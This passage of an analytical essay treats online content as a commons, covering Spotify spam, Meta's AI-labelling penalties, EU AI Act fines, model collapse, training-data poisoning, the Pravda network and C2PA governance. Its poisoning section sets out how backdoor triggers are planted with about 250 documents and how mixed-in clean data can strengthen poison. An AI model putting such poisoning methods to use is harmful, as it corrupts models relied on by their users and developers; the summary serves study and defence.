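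The platform could get the same effect at less cost to honest newcomers by paying from the first day but holding each day's earnings for 30 days, and keeping them if it removes the account in that time. This again leaves the operator 21 dollars, while an honest newcomer gets everything a month late. The arrangement is harder on honest people whom the platform removes by mistake, because they also lose a month's income.

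Friedman and Resnick discuss two other remedies. An entry fee lets members trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out people who can't afford it or expect to gain little from joining. A 100-dollar deposit would stop the operator in the example and most teenage musicians. The other remedy is to give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace. Encryption can do this without revealing who is behind the name, though someone still has to check that nobody gets two.

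Spotify has gone some way towards fixed identities with a badge for verified human artists. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) reports that more than 300,000 have been verified. If listeners come to distrust artists without the badge, unknown human musicians will face that distrust until Spotify verifies them. A spammer can also avoid the distrust newcomers face by releasing music under an established artist's name. Spotify is testing a tool that lets artists approve releases before they appear on their profiles, and plans to offer it to all artists by the end of 2026.

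For the same reason, platforms' penalties work better on big accounts than on small ones. The 16 channels that YouTube deleted had about 2.2 million subscribers each, and their owners can't get those back by registering a new name. Recommendation feeds weaken this effect because an account with no followers can find an audience in its first week. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that The Velvet Sundown, an AI project that posed as a human band, collected millions of streams on Spotify within weeks in 2025. Spotify's reviewers are starting with artists above a certain audience size, which makes sense for protecting listeners but leaves room for an operator with a thousand small artists.

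### What the removals show

On 20 October 2026 Spotify reported that it had excluded more than 50 million spam or "slop" tracks from recommendations and had removed more than 75 million tracks entirely for serious or repeated violations. EconoTimes points out that Spotify didn't state the period for the second figure, and that it had reported the same number in September 2025 for the previous 12 months. The two announcements may therefore count many of the same tracks.

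The totals measure how much spam Spotify removes, not whether penalties discourage spammers. If spammers gave up, removals would fall, so a falling count would be a better sign. TechSpot reports a Spotify executive's figure of about 100,000 songs uploaded by bots every day, or 36.5 million a year. Spotify removed roughly twice that number, 75 million, in a year. Either it was also clearing out old tracks and human-made spam, or the figures measure different things. Without a yearly count of attempted uploads, nobody outside the company can tell whether spammers are giving up.

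Spotify's listeners in effect monitor its music, much as fishers in a village monitor a shared fishery. Spotify adjusted its filters after studying which tracks listeners ignored, rejected or skipped, and it combines this information with upload patterns and AI detectors. But listeners can't see or change the rules that Spotify builds on their behaviour.

There are no results yet for Meta's December rule, and its starting point is poor. The company's Oversight Board (2026) had already found that Meta relied too heavily on users to declare AI video and on occasional reviews by its policy staff. Indicator's March audit of Instagram supports this assessment.

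Instagram caught only one post in seven in that audit. That rate could still be enough against a habitual offender if the misses are random, since an account that posts one unlabelled AI image a day would have a 99 percent chance of being caught at least once within a month. But if the detector misses everything made with a particular tool, that tool's users will never get even the first notice. Indicator's results look more like the second case, since Meta did not seem to add signed records to pictures made on its own site.

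Some striking reports of hidden AI accounts predate the new rules. In the summer of 2026, WIRED found more than two dozen apparently AI-generated men promoting a dating app on Instagram, and The New York Times found hundreds of AI doctors, healers and wellness figures on social media. These reports show why Instagram acted in August, but they aren't evidence that its rule failed. Harrison Dupré's evidence is more worrying because Meta's older rules already covered the content. *Futurism*, the magazine Harrison Dupré writes for, has found that Meta repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. Meta staff have told The Guardian that the company's move to automated moderation was a "mess", which Meta disputes.

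### Penalties for real photographs

Meta acknowledges that its systems will sometimes be wrong, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects wider enforcement to bring more false positives. In 2024, Instagram put a "Made with AI" tag on real photographs because the photographers had used certain Photoshop tools. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024), these tools could trigger the tag even when at least 99 percent of the picture was untouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info." Mistaken tags caused photographers some embarrassment then, but a mistake now can make them lose their audience.

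Repeat-offender rules make such mistakes more serious. Suppose a photographer posts one genuine picture a day, Meta's systems wrongly flag 1 percent of genuine pictures, and three flags in a year make a repeat offender. (Meta's real error rate and threshold may be quite different.) The photographer can expect between three and four flags a year and has about a 70 percent chance of getting at least three. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is below 1 percent. Mistakes caused by editing software are worse because they recur for the same person. The monitors Ostrom describes usually know the user and can tell an accident, such as a broken sluice, from a theft, while an automatic system counts accidents and deliberate violations alike as breaches.

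The two ways to regain eligibility for recommendations also give honest people a reason to make false declarations. A photographer who knows a picture is real can request a review and wait, or declare that AI made it and become eligible again. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* notes that a successful appeal restores a profile's eligibility. However, a news picture will still have missed the viewers who would have seen it on the day it was taken. Some photographers will presumably make the false declaration to save time, and if one of those pictures later matters, anyone who wants to dismiss it can quote the photographer. Temporarily restoring reach while the review is pending would remove most of this pressure, but it would also give some extra reach to people who appeal in bad faith.

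### The interests of the company that punishes

On a commercial platform, the same company writes the rules, runs the detector, imposes the penalties and earns money from the content. Meta invests heavily in AI and has built its chatbot into Instagram and Facebook. In July 2026 it withdrew an Instagram tool that generated images of other users after talent agents and the actors' union objected, but it kept more than 30 other effects based on the same image model.

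This may help to explain why Meta penalises hiding AI use but not using it. A labelled AI influencer can still attract viewers, and Meta can still sell advertisements next to the posts. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* notes that the policy encourages AI personas to earn money openly, and that Meta's definition of "original" content doesn't exclude them. But the policy can also reasonably be defended, because readers may enjoy a cartoon cat or an invented singer, and the harm to the information environment comes from mistaking them for something else. Some members of the Oversight Board thought labels alone were not enough for AI content likely to deceive people on important matters, and wanted Meta to demote such posts or stop recommending them even when labelled.

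Spotify has no tool of its own for generating music that the public can hear, according to Tubefilter, but it lets people earn money from songs made with other companies' tools. It pays musicians from a pool that it divides largely by share of streams. The pool is subtractable in Ostrom's sense, since every dollar that goes to a spam track comes out of other artists' payments. Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* reports total payouts of $10 billion in 2024. If spam took 1 percent of the streams, it would take about $100 million from other musicians and leave Spotify's own share much the same. Spotify therefore has less direct reason than musicians to spend money on enforcement, although it needs to keep both musicians and listeners.

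Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, says platforms generally encourage people to use AI while trying to limit what they make with it. Snapchat still recommends videos edited with its own AI tools. But users' annoyance can change what a company sees as its interest. In the summer of 2026, LinkedIn added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop" and replaced its tool for rewriting users' posts with one that only proofreads.

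### Fines under Article 50

Breaking the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros, or up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds 500 million euros. The fines apply to AI companies that fail to mark AI-generated content and to publishers that fail to disclose it, but not to people who post for fun.

For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum fine is the lower figure. The account that earns 5 dollars a day takes in 1,825 dollars a year, so it could be fined at most about 55 dollars, or 11 days' earnings. An operator with 200 such accounts would risk about 11,000 dollars out of an annual income of 365,000 dollars. A regulator would first have to find the operator, who may live outside Europe.

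The fines are better suited to AI companies and well-known brands, which have a lot to lose and can't easily change their names. The Act also allows sanctions to start small. National authorities may issue warnings, and when they set a fine they must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate.

It is unclear whether any regulator has imposed a fine yet. Donatas Smailys, whose company connects brands with human video creators, told Gupta in August that regulators were already fining brands, but he named no case, and the rules were then three weeks old. The grace period for older AI systems did not end until 2 December 2026, the day Meta announced its new penalties.

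## Contamination of training data

A platform can stop recommending an unlabelled post, but by then a crawler may have copied it into training data, where the penalty has no effect. AI text can harm the models that learn from it without anyone intending this, because later models train on the output of earlier ones and lose variety. An attacker can also plant documents on the web to change how a model behaves. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) treats the attacker's intent as a main difference between the two problems. How each problem scales matters as much for governance. Accidental contamination gets worse as the share of AI text grows, so adding good text helps. Poisoning seems to depend on the number of planted documents, so adding good text helps much less and can even make things worse.

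### A bell curve that learns from its own output

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A simple example is a model of people's heights that is just a bell curve, defined by its average and its variance, or spread. The first model fits its curve to the heights of 100 real people, then generates 100 new heights. The next model fits its curve to only those generated heights, and the process repeats.

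Each fit tends to come out a little too narrow, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sampled points than the true average does. With 100 points, the fitted variance is on average 99 percent of the variance of the curve that produced them. After *k* generations, the expected variance as a share of the original is

(1 − 1/100)^*k*

which is about 37 percent when *k* is 100. A typical series of models does worse than that. Half of them are below about 13 percent by then, and a few lucky ones pull the average up.

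Statisticians usually correct for this narrowness by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) apply this correction in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* and find that the curve still collapses. The expected variance stays at 100 percent of its original value, but the variance in every series eventually shrinks to nothing. This happens because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. A variance that rises by 10 percent and then falls by 10 percent ends up at 99 percent. After 100 generations, the typical series is down to about 36 percent, while a few very wide ones keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for judging collapse by a single series, since a company trains one line of models, not thousands.

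Both versions collapse slowly when there is a lot of data. Suresh and colleagues show that the spread disappears after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each, so with a million samples it would take about a million generations. The time it takes a model to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text. Their formula implies that a word that occurs once in a very large collection has about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten generations, while one that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive.

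Real chatbots lose rare material faster than this because developers usually set the temperature low enough to favour likely words. If people write one spelling 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, a model with a temperature of 0.5 squares these shares before sampling, and writes the rarer spelling only 1.2 percent of the time. A second model that learns only from the first and has the same temperature would write it 0.015 percent of the time.

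### From church towers to jackrabbits

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem famous. The researchers took a small pretrained language model from Meta and trained it further on a standard collection of encyclopedia text. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each passage in the collection, and the researchers trained the next model on these continuations.

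Training on the real text had cut the model's perplexity on this material from 115 to 34 (lower is better). Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher in later models trained on generated text. By the ninth generation, a model prompted with a passage about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. In another run, each generation was also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, and performance declined only slightly, though newspapers paid less attention to this result than to the jackrabbits.

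The set-up was harsh in two respects. Except in the 10 percent run, each generation's data replaced all earlier data. The models also generated text by searching for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing words at random. This search removes unusual text, much as a low temperature does.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if new data joins the old instead of replacing it, as happens on the web. They could answer exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between some inputs and an output. Let *E* be the first model's error. If each generation trains only on data from the one before, the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*. If every generation trains on all the data so far, including the original, the error is

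*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64 × *E*. The first model's error is itself *σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), where *σ*² is the amount of random noise in the data, *d* the number of inputs and *T* the number of examples that each generation adds.

The squares come from dilution. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted line a tenth as far as it would alone and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

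A larger dataset does not by itself stop error from accumulating. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a case in which each generation of model trains on as much data as if all earlier data had been kept, but all of it comes from the previous model. The error then grows slowly but without limit.

| Generations | Only the latest data | Only the latest data, in growing amounts | All data kept |
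|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × *E* | 1 × *E* | 1 × *E* |
| 10 | 10 × *E* | about 2.9 × *E* | 1.55 × *E* |
| 100 | 100 × *E* | about 5.2 × *E* | 1.63 × *E* |

Experiments with small neural networks mostly followed the same pattern. Language models trained on simple children's stories got worse when model-generated stories replaced the original data, but not when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, which the experiment treated as real data. Image models trained on photographs of faces were a partial exception. Keeping the old photographs slowed their decline but didn't stop it, and the models stopped generating faces with glasses.

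### Eight meanings of collapse

By 2025 researchers disagreed about whether model collapse was a serious threat, partly because they defined it differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers meant error that grows without limit, while others meant any increase in error, a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, or the appearance of material unlike anything in the real data. In one graph, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who made the graph called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that collapse had been avoided.

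Even a bell curve repeatedly refit to its own samples fails in two ways. Shumailov and colleagues proved that its expected error grows without limit as its spread shrinks to nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error grows because the average drifts, not because the spread shrinks. Each refit moves the average by a small random amount and nothing pulls it back, so over many generations it can end up any distance from the truth.

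Schaeffer and colleagues predict that AI text on the web won't make future models useless, because existing web data remains available after a model is trained and the leading companies already hold text from before ChatGPT. They do expect models to lose rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so the two papers are not independent. Xie and Hu's review is more pessimistic, reporting that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider the damage irreversible. Much of the difference comes from how strictly each side defines collapse, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* observed in December 2025 that the field still had no general definition.

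The choice of comparison matters most for the commons. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. A developer with 10 trillion words written by people and 3 trillion written by AI can't make that comparison, because there aren't another 3 trillion human words to use. The developer only wants to know whether training on all 13 trillion words works better than training on the 10 trillion. It may well, even if 13 trillion human words would have worked better still. AI text can therefore be worth collecting for each developer and still leave all of them with a poorer resource.

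### Mixtures, and synthetic data that helps

The newest theory deals with mixtures of real and synthetic data, which is what the web contains. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that mixing in synthetic data leaves an error that adding more data of the same mixture cannot remove. If a share *p* of the examples comes from an earlier model, training moves the new model a fraction *p* of the way towards the earlier model's mistakes, so the lasting squared error is about *p*² times the earlier model's, or one sixteenth if a quarter of the data is synthetic.

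Suppose a word has two spellings, and people use the rarer one 10 percent of the time. If three-quarters of the training text always comes from people and the rest from a model sampled at a temperature of 0.5, the rarer spelling's share falls to about 7.7 percent and stays there. It would fall to nearly zero only if the share of human text did. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees in *Preventing Model Collapse* about how much fresh human data is enough to prevent collapse. They note that an earlier minimum was not useful to developers of systems as complex as language models.

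Training on synthetic data can also fail on rare cases. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) shows that when synthetic data doesn't cover part of the real world, training on it provides no way to distinguish a good rule from a terrible one for that part. Under certain smoothness conditions, the extra error is limited by the probability that a real case falls outside the synthetic data's coverage. A medical model could therefore do well on common illnesses but be unreliable on a disease missing from its synthetic data.

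AI developers also make synthetic data on purpose, for example by having a model rewrite ordinary web pages as tutorials or other structured text. The rewriting model may reproduce test questions it has memorised, which would inflate the test scores of models trained on that text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies this method and reports that, in the worst case found, such contamination affected 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057 percent.

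Raw web text isn't necessarily better training data than synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the words in Common Crawl matched the test text more closely than those in the other training collections, but a model trained on Common Crawl did not perform especially well on later tasks.

Another method, in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), starts with a verified set of questions and answers. A model generates many new questions, and the developers keep those that target its current weaknesses. A stronger, verified source answers them. Each new model starts from the same original base and trains on everything verified so far.

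These methods add information the model didn't already have, such as the facts on the original web page or the knowledge of the source that supplies the answers. A chatbot answer that somebody pastes onto a website without reading it adds no such information. So the share of AI text on the web is only a rough guide to the harm that training on it will do.

### About 250 documents

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase chosen by the attacker. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

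Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained the larger models on more text, as is usual. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

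One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a finished chatbot further to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

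An attacker could plausibly get that much text into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the text collected from Wikipedia, or about 0.27 percent of a typical public training collection. That is nearly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

But a model that writes gibberish after a secret phrase is mostly a nuisance. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that companies give a model before release, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. The result may not carry over to ordinary falsehoods. Nobody else uses the attacker's secret phrase, so 250 documents can determine how a model responds to it, whereas a model trained on a false claim about a famous event also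 learns from everything else people have written about that event.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data made no difference in those experiments, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data makes poisoning work. The paper builds on the known finding that a model can pick up habits from text written by a copy of itself, even when the text is unrelated to the habit. The researchers told one copy of a small model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists still answered every question in English.

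The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. Now the second copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect. Other experiments gave similar results:

| What the poison teaches | Poison alone | With clean data of the same kind |
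|---|---|---|
| Answering Michael in German | 0% | 72% |
| Writing as if in the 19th century, after learning outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers, after learning to cheat on tests | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading a handwritten 5, 6, 8 or 9 with a white patch as a 7, after learning to misread patched digits from 0 to 4 that way | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The likely explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the name with the task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German to the task, because the task is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary question isn't a number list. The clean examples show that number lists don't go with German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model. If *P* is the number of poisoned examples and *N* the number of closely matching clean ones, the share of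 the habit that appears is

1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *N*))

where *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists blaming the task and the name. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, which they chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3 percent, and 100,000 clean ones raise this to 76 percent.

The researchers gave small models further training on poison they had made themselves. Clean data on other subjects had no such effect in the German experiment, and Clarke and colleagues haven't tested training from scratch. Still, the result complicates monitoring a shared resource. A Wikipedia volunteer can judge an article by itself, and a company might check each dataset it buys in the same way, but a dataset can pass that check and still cause harm when mixed with another. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing tags and templates that identify a source before mixing data, but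 they haven't tested this.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Few people read the sites. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites might be meant for AI crawlers and called the practice "LLM grooming".

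Two audits that year had conflicting results on whether it works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims in 33 percent of answers. Later in the year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues questioned four chatbots for a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, often to cast doubt on them. These references appeared mostly on subjects that reliable sources had covered little, so the researchers attributed them more to gaps in coverage than to deliberate manipulation.

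Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: one neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that imitated somebody trying to produce propaganda. The last two push chatbots toward repeating the claim, so the 5 percent figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see.

Neither audit shows that the network has poisoned any training data. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has usually found it through a live search. A company can drop the site from its search results within hours, but removing a claim that a model learned in training is much harder. The gaps in coverage matter for both search and training, because there is little other information to contradict a false claim on a subject that nobody else covers.

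### Why filtering is hard

Developers mostly clean the same raw data separately. Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists nine open training collections that draw on Common Crawl and compete on how well they filter it. The web text used to train the GPT and Llama models also draws on it.

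Filtering by quality doesn't necessarily remove AI text. Some filters keep pages that a language model can easily predict, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that learned what good text looks like from Wikipedia. Chatbot prose is predictable and often resembles an encyclopedia, so such a filter may well favour it. Filters also discard useful material. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared five filters with no filter, and models with at least 330 million parameters eventually learned more from the unfiltered pages. Those pages dated from before 2023, so the comparison doesn't show what removing AI text would do.

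AI detectors test for the right thing, but they are expensive or inaccurate at this scale. At the prices that Desai and colleagues measured, checking 3 billion new pages would cost about $81 million with a cheap general-purpose model and $1.1 billion with Pangram. If 24 percent of pages are AI-written, the free detector that Visokay and colleagues ran on web pages would cut that share to about 8.5 percent, based on its error rates for English. But it mistakes human writing for AI text far more often on pages that mix English with another language, so filtering with it would remove some of the rare material that developers most need to protect.

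*SynthSentry* (2026) uses fewer resources by scoring a whole collection at once for signs of AI text. Legal, medical and programming texts are naturally repetitive, so the paper checks those fields separately for false alarms. A score can help a developer choose between two collections, but it can't identify the AI-written pages in either.

### Who bears the damage

AI companies both cause accidental contamination and suffer from it, which should give them more reason for restraint than Hardin's herders have. Suppose five equal companies train on the same web, and a batch of AI text earns one of them $3 but does $10 of damage to their models in total. That company bears $2 of the damage and comes out $1 ahead, so it still produces the text. With 1,000 companies, it would bear only $0.01. But the companies' customers usually decide what goes online, and most of them never train a model, so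 they bear none of this damage.

The damage is also uneven. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect these groups to suffer more when rare material is lost. A model can improve on every average score while getting worse at a minority language. Its developer then has little commercial reason to notice, and the people who do notice can't access the training data.

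Poisoning harms a model's users, who can't inspect its training data either. Noroozian and colleagues add that once a company releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can effectively remove what the downloaded copies have learned.

### The value of old data

Some developers can avoid contaminated data by using text from before late 2022. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues compare this text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which is prized for sensitive instruments because it contains less radioactivity. They fear that companies with large stocks of old text will keep newcomers out of the market. Companies that run email and messaging services have the strongest position because nobody else can collect what their users wrote. Companies with popular chatbots also gather millions of human ratings, which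 a newcomer can't match. A newcomer can hire staff and buy computing power but may be unable to buy such data.

The worry is weaker for public web text. Anyone can still download Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2023, which the filtering experiments used. Burden and colleagues warn that people can falsify the date on a page, but a falsifier can't change the date on which the archive copied it. Newcomers can also use collections such as the Common Pile, which holds 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Their disadvantage lies in private data, material that has since gone offline, and above all text about the years since 2022. An old archive contains nothing about a medicine approved in 2025, and a startup may not be able to afford licences for newer text.

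Burden and colleagues consider several legal remedies. European competition law can force a dominant company to share something its rivals need, but cases are slow and hard to prove, and startups rarely sue companies they hope to work with. The group suggests instead that an international body might hold uncontaminated datasets and charge developers for access, with lower fees or none for research. Data holders would have to share what they have in return for compensation. The proposal resembles a commons with a boundary rule and a maintenance fund. If it covered email providers, it would also put years of private messages into a shared pool, although the group suggests that developers could train on sensitive data without receiving a copy.

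### Shared monitoring, and marks as a filter

Shumailov and colleagues called for the companies that build and use language models to share information about where text comes from. Garrido-Merchán interprets Ostrom's monitoring principle as requiring that people can check the origins of training data. Outsiders can't do this for the leading models. The closest thing to a shared monitor is separate efforts such as Common Crawl's open archive and the studies that estimate how much of it is AI-written. None of these is set up to warn developers about particular pages.

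There is a good economic case for a shared public filter. If ten developers each spent $81 million checking the same month's pages, they would pay $810 million for work that one organisation could do once. Poisoned documents strengthen the case, since a developer who finds 250 of them has little reason to tell its rivals, although doing so would take almost no effort. But a public filter would let attackers test their documents until they passed. Developers also want different things from a filter. For example, a page of bad spelling is useful for building a spelling checker.

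The marks that companies now add to AI content for readers' sake could do some of this work more cheaply than detectors. Xie and Hu note that researchers have proposed using watermarks to filter training data. One advantage of this use is that developers can accept many more false alarms, because wrongly discarding a web page is much less serious than wrongly accusing a student. In the earlier example of 25-word passages, raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 10 percent would cut the share of marked passages that go undetected from about half to about 15 percent. This advantage disappears if the false alarms fall mainly on one kind of writing.

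For now, a company can search the web only for its own watermark, since the others keep their keys secret. This would help the largest companies most, because they produced more of the AI text online, so watermarks could widen the gap between them and newcomers. The companies could close that gap by running their detectors over each new Common Crawl snapshot and publishing a list of flagged pages, without revealing any keys. The list would miss AI text published before watermarking began and text from models that don't add watermarks. Signed records are little help here, because they are lost when text is copied.

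Developers with a list of pages marked as AI-generated would still have to decide for themselves what to train on. Some marked text is checked and useful, including a growing share of mathematics papers, while much unmarked text is junk that people wrote. The list would also do almost nothing against poisoning, since an attacker who needs only 250 documents can write them by hand.

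## Who makes the rules and who settles disputes

A shared list of AI-written web pages would need someone to decide what goes on it and someone to hear appeals from owners who say their pages were listed by mistake. Valencia's farmers handle both jobs by electing trustees who run the canals and judge disputes. Ostrom's remaining principles cover these jobs: a say for users in changing the rules, cheap dispute settlement, the right to organise, and governance in nested layers.

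The information environment has no Water Court, but four arrangements each do part of its work:

| | Who writes the rules | Whom they bind | How a rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA, for provenance records | A steering committee of 11 organisations | Members, and companies with approved products | By consensus or a three-quarters vote of the committee |
| EU Code of Practice, for marks and labels | Independent chairs, after workshops with companies and civil society | Organisations that sign | Through periodic updates |
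| Dispute bodies, for platform decisions | Mostly the platforms | Meta's Oversight Board binds Meta on single posts. The EU's out-of-court bodies bind nobody | The platform decides, often after advice |
| Community Notes, for misleading posts on X | X | The people and AI accounts that write notes, and the people who rate them | X decides |

### Eleven seats at the C2PA

An introduction for new members by the C2PA (2025) lists three levels of membership. A steering seat cost $27,000 and was by invitation only. General members applied and paid $5,000, and anyone could become a contributor for free.

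In November 2026 the C2PA's *Membership* page listed 11 steering members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic, which verifies photographs. At least seven of them offer generative AI tools. The 37 general members include camera makers, the Associated Press and WITNESS, a human rights group that has warned about the privacy risks of provenance records. X, which joined the steering committee in 2021 as Twitter, is now one of several hundred contributors. Anthropic attaches C2PA records to Claude's files but is not listed as a member.

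Under the coalition's charter, part of the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), the steering committee must seek a consensus and vote if it can't reach one. A motion needs the support of three-quarters of the active members. If all 11 are active, it needs nine votes (three-quarters is 8.25), so any three members can block it. The seven AI companies can't pass a rule by themselves, but three of them could block one that would be expensive for their platforms.

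Contributors don't take part in these votes. Only steering members can appeal, and only over procedural errors. The committee's own chair decides the appeal. An earlier version of the agreement from the Joint Development Foundation also allowed appeals against the decisions themselves. Members need approval to disclose anything unpublished from the discussions. WITNESS can argue for the people who film abuses, but it may therefore not be free to tell them how the companies answered.

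The committee also governs the trust list, which determines whose signatures checking tools accept. When its programme for approving products began in 2025, companies had to sign a legal agreement but mostly vouched for themselves. Scott Perry, who administers the programme, told the digital-trust project Trust over IP that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable." *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) lists the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark, as the planned date for adding independent checks.

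A group of newspapers could approve its own signers without going through the committee. According to the C2PA, every checking tool must recognise the official list, but the tool's makers can add other certificate authorities. Only tools that adopted the newspapers' list would accept their signers.

Standards bodies often work like this, and the companies that must build a standard into their products know most about what is practical. But the C2PA makes its approval agreements with companies, so the photographers whose certificates Nikon revoked have no standing under them. A Valencian farmer, by contrast, can take a complaint to the court and vote for one of its judges.

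### Drafting and signing the EU Code

More people could take part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice on marking and labelling. The European Commission publicly called for participants and appointed independent chairs to lead two working groups, one on AI companies' marks and one on publishers' labels. The first workshops, in November 2025, brought together AI companies, makers of detection tools, industry associations, civil society groups and researchers, according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs took written comments on a second draft until 30 March 2026 and finished the Code in June.

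Participants could comment, but the chairs decided what went into the text. Companies also had influence because the Commission wanted their signatures and they could refuse to sign, while civil society groups had no comparable leverage. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), an organisation has to sign a whole section and can't pick individual commitments. This stops companies from choosing only the easy commitments, but it also gives the drafters a reason to make contested measures optional.

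WITNESS (2026), which took part in the drafting, complains that the Code's most meaningful safeguards are optional, which makes it easier to sign than to enforce. An article in Tech Policy Press identifies the main gap as provenance information, which the final text encourages but does not require companies to supply. As a result, a reader may learn from a mark that AI was involved but not what it did.

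The number of signatories grew from about 190 at the end of July to 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for AI companies and 219 the one for publishers, so 56 signed both. Among the C2PA's 11 steering members, only Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the section for AI companies. Amazon, TikTok, Apple and Elon Musk's xAI had signed neither section.

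Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the law and show by other means that they comply, and they may face more requests for information from regulators. Signatories can withdraw by letter. The Code therefore offers companies an easier way to prove compliance, and the law gives them a reason to sign. Ostrom's communities seldom had a state prepared to act if they failed to agree.

The Commission expects to update the Code as the technology changes. It planned two task forces from September 2026 to share good practice and advise on how the rules work, and invited the signatories to join them. If the task forces shape the updates, the companies will have more say over the next version than WITNESS or the people who read the labels.

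### Appeals against the platforms

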